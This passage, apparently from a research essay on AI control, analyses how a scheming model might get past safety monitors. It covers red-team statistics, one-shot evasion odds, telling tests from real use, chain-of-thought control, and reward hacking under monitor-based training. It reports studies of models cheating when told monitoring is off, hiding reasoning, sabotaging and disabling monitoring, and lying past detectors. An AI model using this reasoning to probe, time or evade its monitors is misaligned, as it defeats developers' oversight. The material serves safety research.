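The formula assumes that miss rates are normally distributed, but those in the twenty-option example are not. Their mean is 3.45% and their standard deviation is 10.7 points, so the formula gives a miss rate of about 23% for an attacker with perfect knowledge, when the true rate is 50%. A normal distribution makes one large hole in an otherwise good monitor very unlikely, but that is the kind of flaw a red team looks for. An evaluator who fits the formula to the options tried so far could badly underestimate what further search would find.

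Hu and Tang found outliers in the other direction. Most of their rewritten instructions were somewhat worse than the original, and a few were disastrous. They predicted what share of the winner's measured advantage was real, then compared the predictions with the observed shares. The predictions were off by 0.034 on average when they used the actual distribution of effects, and by 0.064 when they assumed a normal distribution.

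The formula also assumes that all options come from one population and that the attacker judges them all equally well. *Optimizing selection* makes this point about breeding, where candidates often come from several families. A red team's options may also fall into families, some familiar and others barely explored, and a single value of *r* won't describe both.

The options can also share an error. If the test tasks happen to be easy for the attacker, every option looks better than it is. This doesn't change which option ranks first, but it inflates the reported miss rate, and running more trials on the same tasks won't correct it. Hu and Tang's model therefore treats shared error as a separate term.

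Finally, the formula treats trials as free. That is roughly true for a red team but not for a deployed model.

### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a model's harmful actions, and the developer stops the model the first time it is caught. The model then gets 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, counting the one that ends its run. Its chance of ever getting an action through is 20%, however many attempts it planned, because it gets no second attempt if the first is caught. A red team with the same 20% chance on each of twenty independent attempts would have an almost 99% chance of getting through at least once.

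This protection depends on the developer acting on the flags. If attempts are independent, a limit of three refusals in a row, like the one in Claude Code, would give the model a 49% chance of succeeding before reaching the limit. If only one flag in ten leads the developer to stop the model, it gets 12.5 attempts on average and has a 71% chance of at least one success. To argue that a hostile model would get few attempts, a developer therefore needs to show both how often the monitor raises a flag and how often a flag ends a run.

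Stopping early also limits what the model can learn. If 10,000 instances each choose blindly among the twenty options of the first example, the monitor catches 9,655 of them at the first attempt. Of the 345 that get through, 250 have found the weak spot, so an instance that succeeds could conclude that it has a 72% chance of having found it and use the same option again. The instances that are caught learn only that their choice failed, and by then they can no longer use that knowledge.

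In bandit problems, "simple regret" measures how far a strategy's final choice falls short of the best one, when the trials beforehand don't count. "Cumulative regret" adds up the shortfalls of all the trials, because each one counts. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prove that the smaller a strategy's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. A red team can focus on its final choice, so it can try options that will probably fail just to rule them out. A model that has to avoid failures while it learns can't explore as thoroughly and will probably end up with a worse option.

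### What silence can teach

A cautious model might try to learn from the absence of any reaction. The statistics of rare side effects show how far this could get it. If a drug trial with *n* patients finds no case of a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Doctors call this the rule of three. It follows from asking which rate *p* would produce no cases at all 5% of the time:

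(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation is good for *n* above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now call for it when a trial has found no cases.

A model that has taken twenty actions without a reaction can rule out only that the monitor flags more than about 14% of such actions. It would need 300 uneventful actions to lower that limit to 1%.

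Even this assumes that the model would have noticed a flag. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a model would notice only one flag in ten, 300 actions with no noticed flag put an upper limit of 10% on the flag rate, instead of 1%.

It also matters whether the actions that drew no reaction were harmful. Harmless actions provide evidence about the monitor's false alarm rate, and a good monitor lets thousands of them pass without a flag. To learn the miss rate, the model has to take harmful actions, which can get it stopped. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches a certain kind of harmful action at most 10% of the time, the model would have to take 29 such actions in a row without a flag. If the true catch rate is exactly 10%, there is a 95% chance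 that the monitor catches the model before it completes the series.

A model may act with less confidence than that. If flags are always visible, even one unflagged harmful action is informative, as the 72% in the example of the 10,000 instances shows. But a model that acts on so little evidence takes a risk that a red team doesn't need to take.

Evaluators can also read too much into a clean result. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and the monitor catches all of them, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 1%, but only for that mix of attempts. If the team tried each of twenty options fifteen times, the limit for any single option is about 18%. An option with a true miss rate of 10% would have a 21% chance of being caught all fifteen times, and a model that happened to prefer it would evade the monitor far more often than the overall result suggests.

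### The luck in a winning score

When a red team picks the option with the best score, it selects for luck as well as quality. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who chooses the alternative with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three alternatives are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, entirely through luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of the paper's figures, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

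In the table of noisy trials, with one trial per option, the chosen option has a measured lead of 5.91 but a true lead of 0.59, so nine-tenths of its apparent advantage is luck. With a hundred trials per option, the measured lead is 1.95, and almost all of it is real.

This error is separate from the gap between an attacker that has practised and one that hasn't. A true lead of 1.79 is a real advantage from practice that a deployed model may not have. A measured lead of 5.91 includes luck, which isn't a real advantage even for the red team that reported it. An evaluator who compares a red team's best score with a model's first attempt will mix this luck with the effect of practice, unless the score comes from a separate measurement.

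Hu and Tang measured this kind of luck in AI systems. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a task, such as sorting bank customers' questions, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The system used the same small set of test items for scoring in every round. To measure real accuracy, the researchers also scored the instructions on 600 items that played no part in the selection. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the real accuracy with 16 items in the small set, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On the bank questions, scores in the 16-item systems rose by 12.5 points on average, while real accuracy ended slightly below its starting level.

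These were instructions for ordinary tasks, with no monitor and no attacker, so the figures don't apply directly to red teams. But the procedure is much the same, so a red team that keeps whatever got past the monitor on sixteen tasks should expect a good deal of its score to be luck.

### Practising on the test itself

Reusing a test makes the problem worse, because the answers to earlier trials shape the later ones. Ordinary statistical guarantees assume that the analyst chose what to test before seeing the data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who broke this assumption. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 attributes each and labelled every point at random, so that no classifier could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. Half of the points were training data and half were a holdout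 set, which analysts keep back to check their results. The simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to match the labels in both halves and combined them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but 50% accurate on fresh data, because it was overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to accidents of the particular data.

The damage depends on how much the test reveals. If an analyst has received *k* bits of feedback, at most 2^*k* possible histories could have led to the next question. Dwork and colleagues show that the guaranteed limit on the probability of a misleading result grows by the same factor. If one planned test has a one in a million chance of misleading the analyst, then after ten yes-or-no answers the limit is 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After ten scores on a hundred-point scale, there are 10^20 possible histories, and the limit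 is so far above 100% that it guarantees nothing. The result may still be correct, but there is good reason to be more suspicious of a result that a red team reached with detailed scores than of one it reached with bare verdicts.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits this information. If the training data and the holdout set roughly agree on a result, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout value with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The number of results that can be checked reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false 63%.

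Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve a similar problem for machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their method publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so teams learn nothing from small lucky gains. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the first expression grows tenfold and the second by about 26%.

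These are worst cases, and in practice reuse often does less harm. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new test sets for old benchmarks. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, so repeated use of the old sets was probably not the main cause of the drop. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts often act as if they were using the Ladder, because they respond only to clear improvements.

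That is less reassuring about red teams. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that this explanation has limits. In controlled attacks on four benchmarks for language models, richer feedback consistently led to more overfitting and more false winners, which came first on the reused data but not on new data. A red team looks for quirks on purpose and may see a detailed score after every attempt, whereas most competitors are trying to build a good classifier and exploit a test set's quirks only by accident.

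A developer could limit what its red team sees in the same way, but the team would find fewer real weaknesses. It is usually better to give the team full feedback during its search, then measure its chosen approach again on new tasks. Repeating the winning attempt on the old tasks averages out variation in the monitor's verdicts, but it doesn't remove the advantage of an approach that happened to suit those tasks. If the team changes its approach after seeing the new result, it needs another set of new tasks to measure the revised approach.

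In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported improvement. It also reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the improvements. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's miss rate. If the true rate is 50%, 64 fresh trials give a standard error of 6 points, and reducing that below 2 points takes more than 600 trials.

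A fresh measurement doesn't remove the advantage of practice. In the example of the twenty options, the weak spot will still have a 50% miss rate on new tasks, and a model that chooses blindly will still average 3.45%. A fresh measurement also doesn't put an upper limit on the risk. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. With nine trials per option, the winner in the table has a true lead of 1.32, while the best of the twenty options has an expected lead of 1.87. A red team with few trials can therefore overstate how well its chosen attack works and still miss a better one.

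Evaluating on fresh data can also repeat an error made during selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts choose an option on one part of their data, evaluate it on another, and still get a false result. Their evaluation relies on a model of the world that is accurate on average but wrong about the option they choose. The predicted outcome is about as good as the best possible one, but the actual outcome is zero. A red team could make the same error if it scored its attempts with a simplified imitation of the monitor, or on synthetic tasks that differ from real work. The search would favour attempts that the imitation scores wrongly, and testing on new tasks from the same generator would not reveal the error. The final measurement should therefore use the real monitor and tasks as close as possible to the agent's tasks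 in deployment.

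## How well could a model do with no feedback at all?

Practice against a monitor helps an attacker less if it can already predict the monitor's verdicts, either from what it has read or by reasoning about what a reviewer would notice. A deployed model would also need enough control over its behaviour to carry out its plan. Researchers have partly measured these abilities, mostly in models following a tester's instructions rather than pursuing their own goals.

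### What documents teach a model about oversight

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict a large body of text. That text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction to research papers on scheming. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves. They compared four versions of a small model (6.9 billion parameters), each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version saw ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most of the text about AI. The other two saw the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high.

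Each version then answered questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an evaluator. The ordinary version chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered version 31%. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. These synthetic documents covered the same situations as the questions. On a second set of questions about situations they didn't cover, the documents about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

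These results concern what a model expects an AI assistant to do. The model only had to choose between two written options, which takes no skill at hiding anything, and the test included no monitor. A model that has learned to expect AI systems to deceive their overseers may be more inclined to try deception without being any better at it.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about whether a particular conversation was monitored. They wanted a way to expose models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. They surveyed 13 openly available models and found none that clearly did this, so they instructed two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, to pursue a hidden goal only when confident that nobody would see. They also used a version of GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. In half the tests,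 a notice said monitoring was off. The models usually suspected a trap and behaved well. The researchers then trained them on synthetic documents that made the notice credible, for instance by describing the technical fault behind it, and ran the tests again.

The table shows how often the models took the misaligned action before and after that training.

| Test and model | Notice that monitoring is off: before | After | No such notice: before | After |
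|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer about a drawback (Kimi) | 11% | 90% | 3% | 14% |
| Coding with a faulty test (DeepSeek) | 16% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding with an over-strict scorer (Kimi) | 39% | 100% | 3% | 32% |
| Telling a customer about a drawback (GPT OSS) | 9% | 33% | under 1% | under 1% |

DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests how much of the increase in cheating came from believing the notice more often. Before the training, it accepted the notice in 48% of runs and cheated in a third of those. Afterwards, it accepted the notice in 84% of runs and cheated in two-thirds of those. It never cheated when it doubted the notice. If only the rate of acceptance had changed, the cheating rate would have risen to 0.84 × 0.33, or 28%. The other 30 points came from cheating more often in the runs where it accepted the notice. Perhaps it held the belief more firmly, or perhaps the training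 had made it more willing to cheat.

Haroen and colleagues ran controls for the second possibility on the GPT OSS model. Training on unrelated documents produced no significant increase, and neither did the full procedure on the original GPT OSS, which had not been trained to seek reward. They conclude that a changed inclination explains at most a minority of the effect. The third row of the table fits this conclusion less well, because in that row Kimi also cheated far more often when all the evidence available to it indicated that a monitor was running.

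The size of the effects also calls for some caution. The researchers revised each set of documents about three times, excluded one of three coding tasks after the training had an unintended effect on it, and found in a further test that some notices worked and others made no significant difference. Luck probably explains part of the best notice's lead, as it does for a red team's best attack.

The models acquired a false belief about when they could misbehave safely. The misbehaviour itself was easy, and the researchers recorded whether it happened, not whether a monitor would have caught it. The models acted on the belief because they could not independently check what they had read. A scheming model that relied on a published description of a monitor would have the same problem if the description was outdated or misleading.

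### Should developers keep safety research out of training data?

If models learn about oversight from text, developers could remove that text from the training data. Papers about monitoring explain how monitors work and where they fail, and papers about evaluation describe the tests that developers use to look for scheming. A model that has never read them should be worse at predicting a monitor's verdicts and less familiar with the tests. Filtering would also ease the conflict between openness and secrecy, because researchers could publish their papers while developers kept them away from their models.

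The objection to filtering these papers out of training data is that they contain useful knowledge. Safety researchers use language models as assistants, and developers use them as monitors. A model trained on nothing about scheming would be less help in studying it and might be worse at recognising it in another model's work. A developer could train a separate, unfiltered model to serve as the monitor, but this is expensive. The developer could instead put the relevant papers into the monitor's instructions, but this may not fully replace what a model learns in training.

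The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that adding text works better than removing it, at least for shaping a model's inclinations. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, a far larger share than the literature on monitors would make up, and the filtered model still chose misaligned actions more than three times as often as the model trained on extra positive documents. Adding documents lowered average performance on seven standard benchmarks by at most four percentage points. The benefit also lasted through the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one, so exposure to such text doesn't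 always do lasting damage.

But none of this measures how much the filtered model knew about monitors, which would matter to an attacker trying to predict one. To limit that knowledge, a developer could use a much narrower filter that removes details of particular monitors and tests but keeps general discussion of AI. The model would lose little useful knowledge, though the filter would have no obvious effect on its inclinations.

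Filtering the training data also fails if the agent can look things up. BrowseComp is a published test of how well models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test can come across them in its search results. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A developer that wants to keep an agent ignorant of a monitor therefore also has to restrict what the agent can search for.

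### Guessing what a reviewer is looking for

A model that knows little about its monitor can still reason about what the people behind it want. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how such guesses affect six models at OpenAI. In their safety test, an agent working on a long task meets a warning and must decide how to respond. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

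That comparison alone can't show that the guess made the difference, since harder cases might produce both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct aim improved performance substantially, and naming a wrong one reduced it. A scheming model that wanted to look good would face the same difficulty, because without feedback it would have to guess what the reviewer counts as a violation.

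OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring evasion without practice. Testers gave Astra a real coding task in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, along with orders to carry out a sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring, without the monitors noticing. Some runs included step-by-step instructions for the sabotage, and others stated only the goal. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that saw only the chain of thought, particularly when it had instructions to follow. Its success rate was close to zero against a monitor that was designed for this test and saw the whole run.

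OpenAI had set up that monitor to miss as little as possible and cared less about false alarms, so a monitor used in a product would probably miss more. In the same test, Astra had some success at keeping OpenAI's production system from raising its most urgent alert, which pages the security team. The system also records less urgent alerts, so avoiding the most urgent one isn't full evasion. Astra was also following instructions. A scheming model would get none and would have to come up with the plan itself, so the runs that stated only the goal are closer to its situation.

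A monitor can also miss violations that nobody designed to get past it. Exame (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many records were involved or why seeing the chain of thought made the monitor worse. The reasoning may have made the actions sound justified. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from Claude Code's monitor to try to prevent this. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, as in its earlier tests, access to the chain of thought helped the monitor. Whether an unpractised model's explanations help or hurt therefore seems to depend on the task and the monitor.

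### Control over the chain of thought

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is more trustworthy if the model can't rewrite its reasoning at will. In early 2026, researchers from three universities and OpenAI published CoT-Control, a test of this ability. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction.

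The first scores were low, ranging from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The same models followed comparable instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time, so they evidently understood the instructions. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, remarked on its mistake, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. The researchers also searched for prompts that would improve control, but the prompts that helped on the instructions used in the search barely helped on new kinds of instruction, so even practice gave the models little general ability.

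GPT-6 Astra scored much higher. OpenAI looked at chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long and found that Astra obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight types of instruction.

Success rates should be compared only for chains of the same length, because a longer chain gives a model more chances to slip. If slips were independent and equally likely at every token, doubling the length would square the success rate. Astra's 60.9% would fall to 37%, Sol's 16.1% to 2.6%, and GPT-5.5's 1.7% to 0.03%. OpenAI's earlier figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.3%, is for chains of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens at the usual four characters per token, so comparing it with Astra's 60.9% would exaggerate the rise. Astra's figure also covers only question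 answering and leaves out the coding tasks in the full test, although OpenAI says the two are highly correlated.

OpenAI hasn't found the cause. In the earlier study, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced control by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. The earlier finding that models hardly react to being monitored may also be out of date. In some cases, OpenAI saw Astra try to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do.

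Following an instruction about form falls far short of deceiving a monitor. The tester supplies the instruction, but a scheming model would have to work out for itself what to leave out, then finish the harmful task without writing down the reasoning it requires. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. That limit is becoming less restrictive, because Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be more capable of evasion, since the summary of OpenAI's next system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

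A model that can't control its reasoning on request can still omit what a monitor needs to see, so the low control scores of early 2026 did not mean that the chains of thought were complete. In a 2025 experiment that Exame recounts, Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models usually left the hint out, though their control scores were the highest and lowest in the range above.

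### Telling a test from real use

A model with one attempt also has to choose when to make it. It could mistake a test for real use and give itself away to its evaluators, or make the opposite mistake and miss an opportunity that may not return.

Hsu and Arnesen compared models' behaviour in their safety test with behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning included a suspicion of being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts in the test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use. The models distinguished the test from real use much better than chance, but they sometimes mistook one for the other in both directions.

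Suppose a scheming model acts only when it suspects nothing, and it suspects 70% of tests and 14% of real situations, close to the middle of those ranges. Each test then has a 30% chance of exposing it. If the tests are independent, its chance of getting through ten of them is 0.7^10, or about 3%. At the highest rate in the study, 83.7%, the chance rises to 17%. Real tests resemble one another, so a model that recognises one is more likely to recognise the next, and its true chances would be higher.

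It also matters how common tests are. An obvious opportunity to do serious harm is rare in ordinary work and common in safety tests. If nine out of ten such opportunities are tests, then a model that sees no sign of a test is still in one with probability

(0.9 × 0.30) / (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.86) = 76%.

A model that suspected 95% of tests, with the same rate of false suspicion, would lower this to 34%. A developer can therefore make acting not worth the risk by running many tests, even if the model recognises most of them, but this protection weakens as the model gets better at recognising tests.

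Models do seem to be getting better at recognising tests, though the rates depend heavily on the test. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than its predecessors, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. A year later, in a test by Apollo Research that OpenAI reports, GPT-6 Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting for how long the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

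All of these figures count suspicion that a model expresses. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also looked for internal activity associated with artificial scenarios. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model voiced suspicion less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so recognising artificial scenarios had been affecting its behaviour even when it said nothing. Anthropic now scores this directly (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

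Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. All six models in the OpenAI study behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a scheming model. One small experiment did find the more worrying pattern, in which a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one artificial environment. The models were also told about the test, and reacting to that is easier than noticing a test unprompted.

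A model that mistakes real use for a test can cause harm even if it isn't scheming. In OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their permitted scope. A model that breaks rules only when it thinks its surroundings are simulated would therefore sometimes break them in real use, where its developer could see it.

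Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 internal coding tasks and let the model continue each one with simulated tools. Another model, asked to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

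## What does a model learn when a monitor's verdict shapes its training?

A deployed model may get only one chance to get past a monitor. During reinforcement learning, the same model can attempt its tasks a hundred thousand times, and if a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, each attempt is a kind of practice against the monitor. Researchers have mostly studied this through reward hacking, in which a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Monitors could help developers stop reward hacking, but a model that loses points for cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

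### From verdict to habit

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. At each training step, the model received 16 problems and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program gave a solution 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. The tests had a loophole that let the model pass without solving the problem. A monitor then checked every solution, and in the standard version any solution it flagged lost 3 points.

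The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each score *R* with the other scores for the same problem and worked out an advantage:

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation.

It then adjusted the model's parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The slightly altered model then attempted the next 16 problems. Over 400 steps, the model made 102,400 attempts.

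Suppose four of the 16 solutions to a problem are correct, eight are wrong, and four are cheats, of which the monitor flags three. The correct solutions and the missed cheat score 3.5, and everything else scores 0.5. The missed cheat gets an advantage of +1.48, the same as each correct solution, while each flagged cheat gets −0.67. The flagged cheats' combined negative advantage outweighs the missed cheat's positive one, so the update makes cheating slightly less likely overall. But it also reinforces whatever distinguished the missed cheat from the flagged ones.

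If the monitor missed that cheat by chance, the effects of such misses cancel out over thousands of attempts. If it regularly misses a certain kind of cheat, that kind becomes a little more common at every training step, so the monitor's miss rate rises even though the monitor hasn't changed.

Wong and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a monitor's errors matters by building artificial monitors that reversed the correct verdict at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The monitors with 10% and 30% error rates suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's errors, but random errors have no pattern to learn. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will suppress cheating during training.

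### Being shaped by a monitor without knowing it

The model never receives the verdict in this procedure. The penalty changes its parameters after the attempt is over, and the model needs no information about the monitor for this to happen. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and need not give an agent any thoughts about reward. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, but Turner sees no more reason for it to start thinking about its reward than about the colour of the walls. In the same way, training could lead a model to write code that a monitor misses without the model ever reasoning about monitors.

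Turner doesn't rule out agents that pursue reward, and a capable model might do better in training if it worked out what the scorer rewarded. Redwood Research describes training as selecting motives through the behaviour they cause, and adds that whether some motives succeed depends on what the model can do. A model that understood the monitor could therefore earn the same scores as one with a habit that happened to score well, and a developer couldn't tell from the scores alone which kind of model they had.

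After training, a model that understood the monitor could change its approach if the developer installed a different one, or apply its understanding to an unfamiliar task, while a model that had only learned a habit would continue it whether or not it still worked. An evaluator could test for this by replacing the monitor, telling the model so, and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, habit is the simpler explanation, because the model worked without a chain of thought and training could produce the result without any knowledge of the monitor.

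### OpenAI's warning and what followed

An OpenAI experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2025 made the problem prominent. They trained a reasoning model with a monitor that read its chain of thought, and penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result by saying that such a penalty can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself. That can leave a developer worse off than with no penalty, because the model still cheats and its chain of thought no longer reveals it.

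One response is to penalise only what the model does and leave its reasoning alone, but that may not be enough. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring outputs alone can also obscure the reasoning, according to Wong and colleagues. This is plausible because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a change that affects one can affect the other.

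Zhou and Tao studied what a developer can conclude when a monitor stops signalling a problem during training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems and penalised it with two related monitors, each of which estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer. They did three runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed. The median reading was zero at the end of all six runs, but the model cheated in 9–16% of its attempts in three of them and 88–94% in the other three. The reading therefore couldn't distinguish a model that cheated occasionally from one that cheated in most of its attempts. Zhou and Tao told them apart by running the code on tests that weren't used in training.

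Six runs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and the researchers chose training conditions in which cheating was already known to be common. But a few runs are enough to show that a low reading from the monitor does not rule out cheating. Once a monitor has shaped a model's training, a developer needs separate evidence to tell whether a low reading means good behaviour.

### When a lie detector makes a model honest

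Training against a monitor can produce an honest model instead of an evasive one, and Cundy and Gleave studied when it does. They created a set of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a true answer, and a false answer that the background contradicted. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, and used the detector to help label the rest. A true answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. These scores represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

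Let *c* be the detector's catch rate, which is one minus its miss rate. A model that lied without regard to the detector would earn on average

2(1 − *c*) − *c* = 2 − 3*c*

per answer. That is less than the 1 point for a true answer whenever *c* is above one third, so indiscriminate lying should stop paying at a fairly modest catch rate. Yet with GRPO, the same family of algorithm that Wong and colleagues used, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers unless the catch rate was above roughly 70–75%. Between one third and that level, lying could pay only if the models favoured lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss. They did, and they got past the training detector almost every time.

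The outcome reversed with better detectors. A model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in only 8%. GRPO used a reward model, a second model trained on the labelled examples to predict how many points an answer deserved. When the detector caught nearly all lies, the examples contained few undetected lies, and the reward model apparently didn't learn what made them successful. At the same catch rate, a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn the pattern, so a catch rate that was high enough here may be too low for larger models.

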